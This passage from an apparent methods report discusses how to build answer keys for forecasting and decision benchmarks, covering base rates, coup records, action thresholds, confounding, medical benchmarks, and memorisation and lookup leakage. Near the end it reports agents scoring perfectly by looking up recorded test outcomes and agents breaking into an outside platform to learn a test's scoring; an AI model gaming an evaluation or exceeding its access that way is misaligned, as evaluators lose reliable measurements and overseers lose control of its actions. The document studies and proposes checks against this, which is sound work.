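SCL's *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts* notes that reference class forecasting largely ignores the details of the proposed project. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and limits. A planner can still reasonably ignore the details, because the method only has to improve on an optimistic estimate. An answer key must meet a higher standard, since it should be more accurate than the responses it grades.

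### When respondents are more accurate than the key

*ForecastBench-Sim* shows how far a base rate can be from the right answer, because it replays each simulated world 1,000 times to get a close estimate of every event's probability. Two of its simulators are Micropolis, a version of the city-building game SimCity run here without a player, and FreeCiv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. The researchers calculated a base rate for each question by averaging the probabilities for matching questions in other cities or games. For events with probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, the average squared difference between the base rate and the replay probability was 0.071 in Micropolis and 0.074 in FreeCiv, a typical error of about 27 percentage points in both.

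In Micropolis, 17 of 24 models came closer to the replay probabilities than the base rates did. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an average squared error of 0.043. If the base rates had been the answer key, a program that repeated them would have scored perfectly, and a forecaster who knew every replay probability would have had an error of 0.071.

Some of the error was unavoidable, because the replays start from the full state of the simulation, while the models are given only a written report. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had only the report, so roughly 0.028 or more of the base rates' squared error must come from ignoring useful information in the text. That is equivalent to a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

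In FreeCiv, by contrast, no model beat the base rates, and the best model had an average squared error of 0.103. The models mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones. The base rates also came from thousands of replays of other games, which is far more evidence than history provides about most events.

A designer can check whether base rates are a suitable answer key for invented events by comparing their accuracy with that of several models on real events of the same kind, recent enough that the models can't know the outcomes. If the models are more accurate, the base rates are a poor answer key for the invented events.

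### A coup in an invented country

The following scenario is invented, but the counts after it are real.

> Before dawn, an armored battalion under Colonel Adda occupies the state television building in Kessara, a small West African republic. The presidential guard joins him within the hour. The president, at a summit abroad, insists he is still in office.

The question is whether the coup will succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Their data give three possible reference classes for Kessara:

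| Class | Attempts | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts, 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% | 45–54% |
| Attempts in Africa, 1950–2010 | 169 | 87 | 51% | 44–59% |
| All attempts, 2003–2010 | 18 | 12 | 67% | 44–84% |

The first two classes give almost the same answer. The third might reflect a real change, but if the underlying rate were 50 percent, 12 or more successes in 18 attempts would still occur about 12 percent of the time. Later data suggest that chance played a part. *Coups and regimes* reports 245 successes in 491 attempts from an updated version of the same dataset. Subtracting the earlier totals leaves 18 successes in 34 attempts, or 53 percent. (This is approximate, because updates may also change old entries.)

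Fifty percent is therefore a good answer if one knows only that somebody has attempted a coup. In the scenario, the presidential guard has also joined the colonel, which probably helps him, and the president is abroad. The dataset lists the country, date and outcome of each attempt but neither of these details. Suppose attempts like this one succeed 80 percent of the time. If the answer key is 50 percent, a forecaster who answers 80 percent gets a squared error of 0.09, while one who ignores the details and answers 50 percent gets zero.

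The overall success rate doesn't limit how much the guard could matter. If guards joined a third of all attempts, an overall rate of 50 percent would be compatible with any success rate from 0 to 100 percent in that third. Researchers could read accounts of all 457 attempts and record what the guard did, but these accounts may mention the guard mainly where it decided the outcome.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent without the conspiracies and 41 percent with them. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumors, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. When they checked 1,259 alleged events from 14 earlier sources, they found that 811 did not meet their definition or could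 not be verified.

Such lists also change. In August 2026, Powell announced that coming updates would lead to "substantial revisions". A designer should therefore keep a copy of the version used to make the answer key.

### What 60 quiet years can establish

A different question, asked before there is any sign of a coup, is whether anyone will attempt one in Kessara in the next year. *Coups and regimes* compares its 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, which gives a rate of about 4 percent a year. But Powell and Thyne found only 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010. With about 190 countries, that is 1.2 percent a year, less than a third of the long-run rate.

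The number of coup attempts varies even more by country than by period. Eleven countries account for 154 of the 491 attempts. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports 23 in Bolivia between 1950 and 1984, and *Coups and regimes* gives the same number for its whole period, so Bolivia apparently had none after 1984. Its average over the whole period is therefore too low for the years up to 1984 and too high for the years after.

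A designer who narrows the class to countries like Kessara may find no coup attempts at all. If the records cover 60 country-years without an attempt, the observed rate is zero, but zero is not a sensible forecast. If the yearly probability is *p*, the chance of 60 years without an attempt is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 4.9 percent. The records therefore rule out only rates above about 5 percent. (The two-sided intervals in the coup table use a stricter standard, which would give a limit of 6 percent.) Forecasts of 1 percent and 4 percent are both consistent with the records, although the second implies four times as many attempts.

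That calculation treats the 60 years as independent, but years from the same country are correlated because a stable country tends to stay stable. A common approximation corrects for this by dividing the number of records by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of years from each country and *r* is the correlation between two years in the same country. If yearly risks average 4 percent across countries with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, *r* is 0.05² ÷ (0.04 × 0.96), or about 0.065.

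| Source of the 60 quiet years | Equivalent independent years | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 60 countries, one year each | 60 | 5% |
| 3 countries, 20 years each | 27 | 11% |
| 1 country, 60 years | 12 | 21% |

South Africa has had no coup attempt since 1950. This is good evidence that its own risk is low, but much weaker evidence about the risk in Kessara, which may be a different kind of country. Even the first row is too optimistic if all 60 countries come from the same calm year.

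### Waiting for real outcomes

The main alternative is to ask about real events and wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated series on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. "Market questions" come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events. New submissions appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days.

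In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI systems had reached the superforecasters' level in May on dataset questions, where looking up data and establishing base rates is especially useful. A test that uses base rates as its answer key mostly rewards skill at finding those rates.

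The comparison with people is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and adjusts the scores for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure, while AI developers now know the question types and data sources in advance.

There are also few human answers to compare. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' overall score gives a set of 57 resolved market questions the same weight as a set of 521 dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, its standard error over 57 questions is about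 0.02, which is larger than that lead.

A newer contest had people and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

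These results make base rates harder to defend as correct answers to forecasting questions. If the best systems weigh details about as well as the best human forecasters, they will often improve a forecast by departing from the base rate.

### What invented questions add

Invented questions avoid this wait, and simulated ones also make rare events much easier to study. The first version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, from June 2026, scored each question against one hidden continuation of a game. The November version uses the replay probability instead. Its Micropolis test includes 940 questions about events with a probability of 5 percent or less. These events had an average probability of 1.5 percent, but the 24 models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent.

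Matching to real records is as fast as simulation but helps much less with rare events, because a simulator can produce another thousand replays while the number of past coups is fixed. If the answer key consisted of 60 years without the event, a forecast of 5 percent would look acceptable even if the true probability were 1.5 percent.

Controlled variation is also easier in a simulation. In one FreeCiv test, models forecast an event and then learned one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost three cities. When the fact changed the probability by more than 5 points, models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Conditional questions like these are important for policy, where people want to know what will happen if a government takes an action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*,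 reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts still considered them worse than top superforecasters on them.

A designer with real records can change a recorded detail and count the outcomes again, but that detail does not necessarily cause the difference in frequency. Suppose banks that receive emergency loans fail more often than other banks. That frequency may be the right answer for a scenario in which a bank applied for a loan and received one, but it is wrong for a scenario in which the government gave loans to all banks, because the banks in the records were already in trouble when they received theirs. *ForecastBench-Sim* answers questions about the effect of an intervention by running the same simulated epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign.

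Simulations lose some connection to real forecasting. Models' scores on *ForecastBench-Sim* had a rank correlation of 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval leaderboard and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses prediction markets, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Invented questions with answers from real records stay closer to real events, although the designer still chooses which situations to describe.

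### Where the records are dense enough

Kahneman and Tversky noted that weather forecasters, unlike most experts, gave ranges for the next day's temperature that were about as reliable as the forecasters claimed. They attributed this to repetition and feedback, since the same patterns recur and forecasters learn the outcome a day later. Matching an invented case to real records needs similar conditions, so good candidates include an invented weather map with complete readings and a short-term question about an ordinary loan.

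Infectious disease records can also supply enough examples, if conditions stay similar. *ForecastBench-Sim* includes a test on historical measles records covering 1,339 state-seasons in the United States. In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, the real number of measles cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82 percent of the time, when it should have been at most 25 percent. Because states share epidemics, it is safer to count the 35 seasons as independent examples than the state-seasons, but even 35 are enough to show an error that large. The last season began in 1962, before measles vaccination, so these records would give badly wrong answers for an invented outbreak in a vaccinated population.

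Project overruns are moderately well suited to answer keys based on real records. There are many completed projects, and percentages make them comparable, so a key could reasonably give the range of overruns for a category such as urban tram lines. A key would be less suitable for a scenario about how much one unusual contract clause will save. There have been enough coup attempts to estimate the average success rate to within about 5 percentage points, but not enough to estimate what difference the presidential guard makes. For the yearly risk of a coup in a particular kind of country, or the risk of a bank failing in a crisis unlike earlier ones, the records can at best show that some answers are far too high or too low.

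## Scenarios that ask for a decision

Many scenarios end by asking what someone should do, such as whether a bank should lend to the bakery or a patient should go to the hospital. A matched frequency isn't enough to answer such a question. The lending decision also depends on how much a default would cost and how much a repaid loan would earn, so two lenders who agree on the 8 percent default rate can have good reasons to decide differently.

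### The action threshold

In the simplest decisions, one either acts or doesn't, and a case is either affected or unaffected. For example, a patient has a disease or doesn't, and the action is to treat. Let *p* be the probability that the case is affected, "benefit" the gain from acting on an affected case and "harm" the cost of acting on an unaffected one. Acting is worthwhile on average when

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm.

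Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (harm + benefit) > harm, so one should act when

*p* > harm ÷ (harm + benefit).

The action threshold is the probability of illness above which treating a patient is expected to do more good than harm. It depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10 percent.

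For the bakery, the action is to refuse the loan, and an affected firm is one that would default. Suppose a default costs the lender $30,000 and any default happens in the first year. A commercial bank earns $2,000 from a repaid loan. A nonprofit lender that exists to support local jobs values a repaid loan at $6,000, because it also counts the value of a growing bakery to the town.

| Lender | Value of a repaid loan | Loss from a default | Threshold for refusing | Average result of lending at 8% | Right decision |
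|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial bank | $2,000 | $30,000 | 6.25% | −$560 | Refuse |
| Nonprofit lender | $6,000 | $30,000 | 16.7% | +$3,120 | Lend |

Both valuations are reasonable, so a scenario that doesn't say who is lending has no single correct decision. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a model should answer a question only if the text gives the costs of both a false alarm and a miss. In one example, a false alarm costs 20, a miss costs 80 and the probability of the event is 30 percent. Acting has an expected cost of 0.7 × 20 = 14 and holding back has an expected cost of 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the model should act. If either cost is missing, the model should say so.

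When a scenario states both costs, the correct decision can be easier to determine than the correct probability. The plausible range for the bakery's default rate, about 5 to 11 percent, is below the nonprofit's threshold, so "lend" is a safe answer. The commercial bank's threshold falls inside the range, so neither answer is safe. Kline and colleagues' 2 percent threshold had the same problem for the woman with chest pain. The designer can often fix this by changing the stated costs until the threshold is well outside the range.

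### When testing is an option

Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) showed that the right choice then depends on how the patient's probability of disease compares with two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the testing threshold, test if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold.

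Both thresholds come from the same kind of comparison. For example, a treatment might bring 9 units of benefit to a sick patient and do 1 unit of harm to a healthy one. A test for the disease might catch 90 percent of cases, wrongly flag 10 percent of healthy people and do 0.1 units of harm to everyone tested. Testing everyone and treating those who test positive then gains an average of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units per sick patient and loses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units per healthy one, before subtracting the harm of the test. If a fraction *p* of patients are sick, the average result per patient is 8.1*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) − 0.1.

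Testing is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 2.4 percent. Treating everyone without a test gives 9*p* − (1 − *p*), which is better than testing when *p* is above 44 percent. Estimates of 5 and 40 percent both lead to testing, so a designer who asks only for the decision will miss the difference between them. The designer will catch the difference between 1 and 5 percent, because an estimate of 1 percent leads to doing nothing.

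### Did the doctors misjudge the probability or answer a different question?

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, start with the probability *p* of a case and calculate how much worse missing it must be than acting needlessly to justify action, rather than calculating what probability justifies action. The ratio is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. For example, a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6 percent chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her is about 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily, and they doubt that it is.

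The same formula shows when a wrong probability would lead to a wrong action. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, the answer key put the probability of pneumonia before the X-ray at 25 to 42 percent, and the median answer was 80 percent. At 80 percent, treatment is justified even if a missed case is only a quarter as bad as needless treatment. At the key's probabilities, a missed case must be at least 1.4 to 3 times as bad. Using an earlier study of physicians' attitudes, Nixon and colleagues estimate that physicians consider a missed case 14.7 times as bad as needless treatment, which puts the threshold for treatment at about 6 percent. A doctor with that attitude would treat the woman at any of these probabilities, so the error would not affect her care.

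Nixon and colleagues also suggest that there may have been no error, because the respondents may have reported how ready they were to act instead of how likely the disease was. If so, their stated odds would equal the true odds multiplied by the cost ratio. The answers would then imply cost ratios of 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for heart disease, which Nixon and colleagues consider realistic. The pneumonia figure is close to the 14.7 from the earlier study.

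This calculation assumes that the doctors' private estimates matched the key, so it can't show that they did. The heart case also fits poorly, because respondents gave a positive stress test far too much weight. Missing heart disease is no worse after the test than before it, so the cost ratio can't explain the excess weight unless respondents had a different action in mind each time. Asking for the probability and the action in separate questions would give respondents no reason to mix them.

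### What the records leave out

The threshold formula requires the benefit of acting. If the scenario doesn't state it, a designer can't read it directly from the records, because each record shows only what followed the action taken. A bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a hospital doesn't know how its surgical patients would have done without surgery. Comparing cases where someone acted with cases where nobody did doesn't supply these missing outcomes.

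Comparing different people doesn't solve this, because doctors and loan officers choose whom to treat or approve, and their reasons often affect the outcome too. This is called confounding. In the following invented example, doctors give the stronger treatment A mainly to severely ill patients:

| Patients | Died after treatment A | Died after treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 2 of 100 (2%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
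| Severely ill | 80 of 400 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All | 82 of 500 (16.4%) | 46 of 500 (9.2%) |

Treatment A has the lower death rate in both groups, yet its overall death rate is nearly twice as high. A designer who matched a scenario to records by age and diagnosis but not severity would mark the worse treatment as correct. If each treatment had gone to equal numbers of mildly and severely ill patients, the death rates would have been 11 percent for A and 17 percent for B.

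In this case, the designer can solve the problem by matching on severity. But often the doctor based the decision on something they noticed at the bedside and never wrote down, and matching on the recorded attributes can't remove that difference. The 16.4 percent is still a good forecast for a patient if we know only that a doctor chose treatment A.

### Evidence that can support a decision key

Randomized trials avoid confounding because they assign treatment by chance. But a trial's result applies to the scenario only if the invented patient resembles the participants in the ways that affect how well the treatment works. Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* that ordinary patients tend to have more illnesses and take more drugs than people in trials.

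A designer can combine matched records with the results of a trial. For example, if 9 percent of similar patients on the standard drug die within a year, and a trial found that a new drug reduces deaths by a third, the estimated death rate on the new drug is 6 percent. The designer can then set the benefit of three fewer deaths per 100 patients against a side effect stated in the scenario. This estimate assumes that the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in the scenario's patient as in the trial.

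Natural experiments use administrative accidents instead of deliberate randomization. Suppose a bank assigns applications to two loan officers in rotation. One approves 70 percent and the other 50 percent. Three years later, 64 percent of the first officer's applicants are still in business, compared with 60 percent of the second's. The 20-point difference in approvals produced a 4-point difference in survival, so a loan raised the chance of survival by 4 ÷ 20, or 20 percentage points, for the firms that only the more generous officer would approve. This calculation is valid only if the rotation ignores the applicants' quality, the officers affect firms only through their decisions, and the generous officer would approve everyone the strict one would. It doesn't measure the effect of a loan on firms that both would approve, and the bakery may be one of them.

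If neither kind of evidence exists, researchers can try target trial emulation. They describe the trial they would ideally run, including who could join, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start, and then look for records that fit. To make the groups comparable, they often match patients on a propensity score, which is a patient's estimated probability of getting the treatment given their history. The method assumes that the records contain every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This is a strong assumption that the data can't confirm.

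### Services that search for similar patients

Stanford has tried answering doctors' questions this way. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a consultation service in which specialists search health records for patients similar to the doctor's own. The idea was earlier called the Green Button. The doctor discusses the question with the team, which then defines the group of patients, searches the records and writes a report. One doctor asked whether a slightly raised level of free light chains, which are antibody fragments in the blood, was a warning of blood cancer. The team found that cancer was more common among 760 patients with such a result than among 1,012 whose result was normal.

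Callahan and colleagues describe the first 100 requests, made between 2017 and 2019. The team completed 83 of them. For an established service, the estimated cost is about $550 per completed request. The other requests failed for reasons that also cause problems in matching: missing data, too few patients, groups that nobody could define, and questions that needed a type of study the service didn't support. Of the completed requests, 48 asked for a description and 35 asked for a comparison of treatments. The answers to ten requests changed patient care.

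One of the ten concerned a child with mononeuritis multiplex, an inflammation of several nerves. Armitage (2021) reports in *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments* that more than 100 similar cases showed that steroids were effective. Callahan and colleagues report, more modestly, that the team listed the diagnoses and treatments of 118 patients of similar age, who had received antibiotics, painkillers and other drugs as well as steroids. The list and further examinations suggested an illness following a viral infection, and the child improved on steroids. The search gave the doctors a useful idea, but a list of treatments can't show which one works best.

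For treatment comparisons, the team measured how often its method found effects that don't exist. It took pairs of drugs and outcomes that earlier projects had classified as unrelated and analyzed them as if a doctor had asked about them. The method found a statistically significant effect for 27 of 137 pairs (20 percent) in one set and 7 of 42 (17 percent) in another, when chance alone should produce about 5 percent. Some of the pairs may really be related, but confounding that the matching failed to remove probably caused much of the excess. A designer who uses such comparisons as a decision key should expect some false effects, even when the confidence intervals are narrow.

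The team also repeated its comparisons in other databases, and the results agreed for 40 of 59 outcomes in one and 39 of 53 in another. Callahan and colleagues note that randomized trials agree with one another 67 to 87 percent of the time, and that studies of insurance claims agree with trials 60 to 80 percent of the time. But agreement between databases is weaker evidence than agreement with trials, because if doctors everywhere give a drug to sicker patients, the drug will look worse than it is in every database.

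Atropos Health, a company that licenses the Stanford technology, later automated much of the work. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) tested the company's ChatRWD system on 50 clinical questions. Many of the researchers worked at the company. A language model turned each question into a study of 63 million patients' records. Nine physicians rated 58 percent of the answers as relevant and based on good evidence, and 44 percent as good enough to justify or change what they do. When answers were not relevant, the most common reason was a badly specified study. In one case, the system's list of migraine drugs included antibiotics. Automated matching for an answer key could make the same mistakes, so someone should check the definitions before counting matching records.

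Low and colleagues included only questions that compared one active treatment with another, so they left out whether to treat at all, which is the question the action threshold addresses. Even with a reliable comparison, somebody would still have to weigh the benefits and harms. The cardiologist Robert Harrington says in Stanford Medicine's *Data dealers* that the service "doesn't tell physicians what to do".

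### Benchmarks that ask for judgment

Most of the recent medical benchmarks get their answer keys for decisions from experts. *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives each of its 2,500 cases a reference answer and a rubric of 30 criteria for a good response. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) collects 9,217 physician scores from earlier studies, including some on how to manage difficult cases. Such keys combine facts that records could supply with judgments about which outcomes matter most.

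In a test of its emergency advice, ChatGPT Health missed about half of the clearest emergencies and wrongly sent about 10 percent of other patients to the emergency department. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tool had failed to recognize the emergencies or had recognized them but set too high a threshold for recommending emergency care. They gave the same vignettes to several models, including GPT-5-mini, which the tool reportedly used, and asked separately for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. All the models' probabilities separated emergencies from other cases very well.

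Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50 percent. This suggests that much of the problem was that the model had not been told how to weigh the two errors. That can't have been the whole problem, because unnecessary referrals should also have increased if the model had only lowered its threshold, and they did not. There were also only 64 of the clearest emergencies, and these appear to be 16 versions each of four vignettes.

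Yamin and colleagues argue that no single way of weighing the possible errors is right for everyone, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different thresholds. Records could supply the probability, but only if the question were more precise. Whether a patient "needs emergency care" is partly a judgment, but a hospital can look up how many similar patients had a heart attack or died within two days.

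Which model is best also depends on how serious each kind of error is. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on how urgently people should seek care, using a four-level scale. On 527 clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85.3 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.3 percent.

| Model | Advice too urgent | Advice not urgent enough | Penalty per 100 cases, equal costs | Penalty per 100 cases, second error five times as bad |
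|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 14.8 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 20.7 | 30.7 |

Gemini does better if advice that is not urgent enough is counted as more than about 2.3 times as bad as advice that is too urgent. Reporting only accuracy amounts to counting the two errors as equally bad.

*AcuityBench* sets aside another 217 cases on which its physicians disagreed. One more physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the panel's middle answer in only six. Outcomes from similar patients might resolve some of these disputes if the physicians disagreed about the danger, but not if they disagreed only about how much risk to accept. *HealthBench* lists risk tolerance among the causes of disagreement in the benchmark, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. They used three AI models to classify the benchmark's criteria and found that about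 70 percent were value judgments rather than facts or procedures, though the share is approximate because the models agreed only moderately.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the threshold formula. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases based on real requests for specialist advice, judging whether each action's expected benefit outweighed its expected harm. The benchmark also counts the harm of leaving out a valuable action. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 percent for the AI systems tested. The three ratings were within two points of each other on a nine-point scale for 95.5 percent of the actions considered appropriate or inappropriate.

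That agreement makes the answer key stable, but it doesn't show that the experts' expectations were right. Researchers could check some of them against records, such as how often a drug causes kidney damage in similar patients, but they might need a trial to find out how much the drug helps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the harm ratings are subjective and come mostly from specialists at academic hospitals. They also told the raters to ignore financial costs, a value judgment that a health service with a fixed budget might not share.

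Some scenarios are written to have no correct answer. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or let the patient leave. In 24 of them, neither option got more than 70 percent of the votes from 25 physicians. Individual models nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, even where the physicians split evenly. Chandak and colleagues use the models' answers to estimate how much weight each model gives to values such as the patient's freedom and safety, without marking any answer right or wrong. Records could show how often similar patients come to harm after leaving, but not how much risk justifies holding someone.

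A designer can often separate these parts:

| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| How likely is this patient to have a heart attack within 30 days? | Matched records |
| How much would treatment reduce the risk? | A trial, or records with a convincing correction for confounding |
| Should this patient have the treatment, given these costs? | The first two answers and the threshold formula |
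| How much risk should a patient be free to accept? | No record or trial; people have to decide |

Asking for the probability and the decision separately also lets evaluators check a model's consistency without any records. If a model estimates that the bakery has an 8 percent chance of default but refuses the loan, even though lending is the better choice at that risk under the nonprofit's stated costs, its two answers are inconsistent, whatever the true default rate is.

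## Keeping models from recalling or finding the answers

A model's answer is evidence of its judgment only if the model worked it out from the scenario. Leakage is any other way of getting the answer. A model may recall the records or a published rate from its training, look them up during the test, or pick up clues to the outcome from the scenario's text. A scenario can also reveal which real person or firm it is based on, which invades their privacy and may let the model find out what happened to them.

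### Recall

Language models learn from web text, which includes many public datasets. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 datasets. In one test, they showed a model several consecutive rows from a random place in a file and asked it to write the next row exactly. GPT-4 passed on four popular datasets, including a list of Titanic passengers.

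Memorization also raised GPT-4's scores. The model predicted whether Titanic passengers survived with 96 percent accuracy. When Bordt and colleagues altered names, identifiers and digits that were irrelevant to survival, its accuracy fell to 82 percent, close to the 79 percent of a simple regression. Similar changes barely affected accuracy on datasets that the models showed no sign of having memorized.

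A model can benefit from knowing a dataset even if it can't reproduce a row. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, therefore tested models with multiple-choice questions. They hid some of the values in a real row and offered five sets of replacements, one of them correct. On a popular census dataset, open models could not reproduce any of 250 rows, but they chose the right values more often than chance. Five of six models also beat chance on a dataset of credit card defaults. Beating chance is fairly weak evidence that a model has seen the data, because it may only know which values are common. Silvestri and colleagues also warn that a negative result doesn't show that a model has never seen the data.

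*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows why such a quiz needs a control. It asks models to pick the original description of a place from among altered versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave published originals an average probability of 0.278, slightly above the 0.25 expected from guessing. But it gave unpublished originals 0.276, so its preference came from something in the wording. A second model, Jev-1.14, chose the original for 38.5 percent of published descriptions and 31 percent of unpublished ones. Chance could explain that difference, although 200 descriptions are too few to rule out some memorization.

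When developers release their training data, researchers can search it directly. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reports such a search for Tabula-8B, an open model that makes predictions from tables. Some of the datasets on which the model did best had test rows that were also in its training data. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve this, because the same records may appear elsewhere under different column names. A model can also learn the answer from an unrelated source. A model asked to name the weekday of a workout, for example, only needs to have seen which dates fall on which weekdays.

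All these tests check for remembered rows, but the answer to a matched scenario is a frequency. A designer who holds unpublished records can test for remembered frequencies by splitting the records at random and publishing only one half. The frequencies in the two halves will differ by chance, typically by about 4 percentage points if the true rate is 8 percent and each half has 100 matching records. A model that answers from general knowledge should come equally close to both on average over many scenarios. If a model trained after publication comes closer to the published half, its training data probably included those figures. The designer can then use the unpublished half for the answer key.

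### Are random combinations of conditions safe?

Some benchmarks use public data but ask about unusual groups, to make the answers harder to recall or find. Renda and colleagues argue that averages for randomly chosen groups are unlikely to appear in print. Their argument is less plausible for groups a designer chooses by hand, because researchers publish rates for the same obvious attributes. For instance, Kline and colleagues' article prints the matched frequencies for common combinations of age, sex and race.

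Nobody seems to have tested the argument directly, for example by comparing models' errors on public data and similar unpublished data. The closest evidence comes from *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, which asked models from 2025 and earlier about ten sources of US statistics. The best open model scored 41 out of 100 on questions with one condition and 33 on questions with two to five. On a subset of the harder questions, a forecaster who always gave the overall population average would have scored 46. Measured against that baseline, nearly all of the models' apparent knowledge would disappear. Models that had memorized the rates for narrow groups should have done much better.

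Other results from the same benchmark are harder to interpret. Models did best on questions from four sources, and three of those publish the exact tables behind the questions. The models may have recalled the answers, or the share of women in an occupation may be easier to estimate than a family's food spending. Models' scores also showed no relation to a measure of whether they had seen the questions before, but a model could have read the rate in a government table without seeing the question.

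The argument also gets weaker with time, because Renda and colleagues have released their benchmark's data and code, and later models may have trained on the questions. A designer who relies on random combinations should draw new ones for each round of testing and keep the old ones to check whether newer models do suspiciously well on them.

### Lookup

Even if an answer has never been published, a model that can use the internet and run code may be able to calculate it. The health survey behind many of Renda and colleagues' questions is free to download, and filtering it by three conditions takes a few lines of code. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, web search did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 questions where it had scored zero. This result is weak evidence about current agents, which can download a file and analyze it.

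Dai and colleagues deliberately gave some coding agents access to the test answers in their simulated worlds. Some of the agents' programs reached perfect accuracy, often by looking up the recorded outcomes. A program using only the memos could not expect to do this, because the memos leave the outcome uncertain. But when the researchers scored the same predictions against the exact probabilities, the agents' average accuracy was below the best achievable from the memos.

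For example, 32 of the 400 firms in the bakery's reference class defaulted. An agent that looks up every outcome predicts 32 defaults and 368 repayments and scores 100 percent. An honest forecaster who can't tell the firms apart does best by always predicting repayment, which scores 92 percent. Suppose we instead score each prediction by the probability that it would be right for a firm of this kind. The agent then gets 0.92 for each "repay" answer and only 0.08 for each "default" answer, for an average of 85 percent, while the honest forecaster still gets 92 percent.

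This check works only if the agent looks up individual outcomes. If the answer key is a matched frequency, an agent with the lender's files can repeat the count, answer 8 percent and get a perfect score. Under any scoring rule, it would get the same score if it had reached 8 percent by judgment.

To test whether a model is looking up answers, a designer can mix scenarios based on public records with similar ones based on private records, and run the model with and without tools. If the tools improve scores mainly on the scenarios based on public records, the model is probably finding those records. Dai and colleagues also inspected the programs that their agents wrote, which is a more direct check but takes longer.

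The usual remedy is to run the test without internet access and store the answer key where the model can't reach it. These barriers can fail. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents taking a security test the month before had broken into an outside platform, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. If the designer wants to know how well an agent does research, it's better to allow lookup and describe the result as a measure of research skill.

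### Clues in the records and the text

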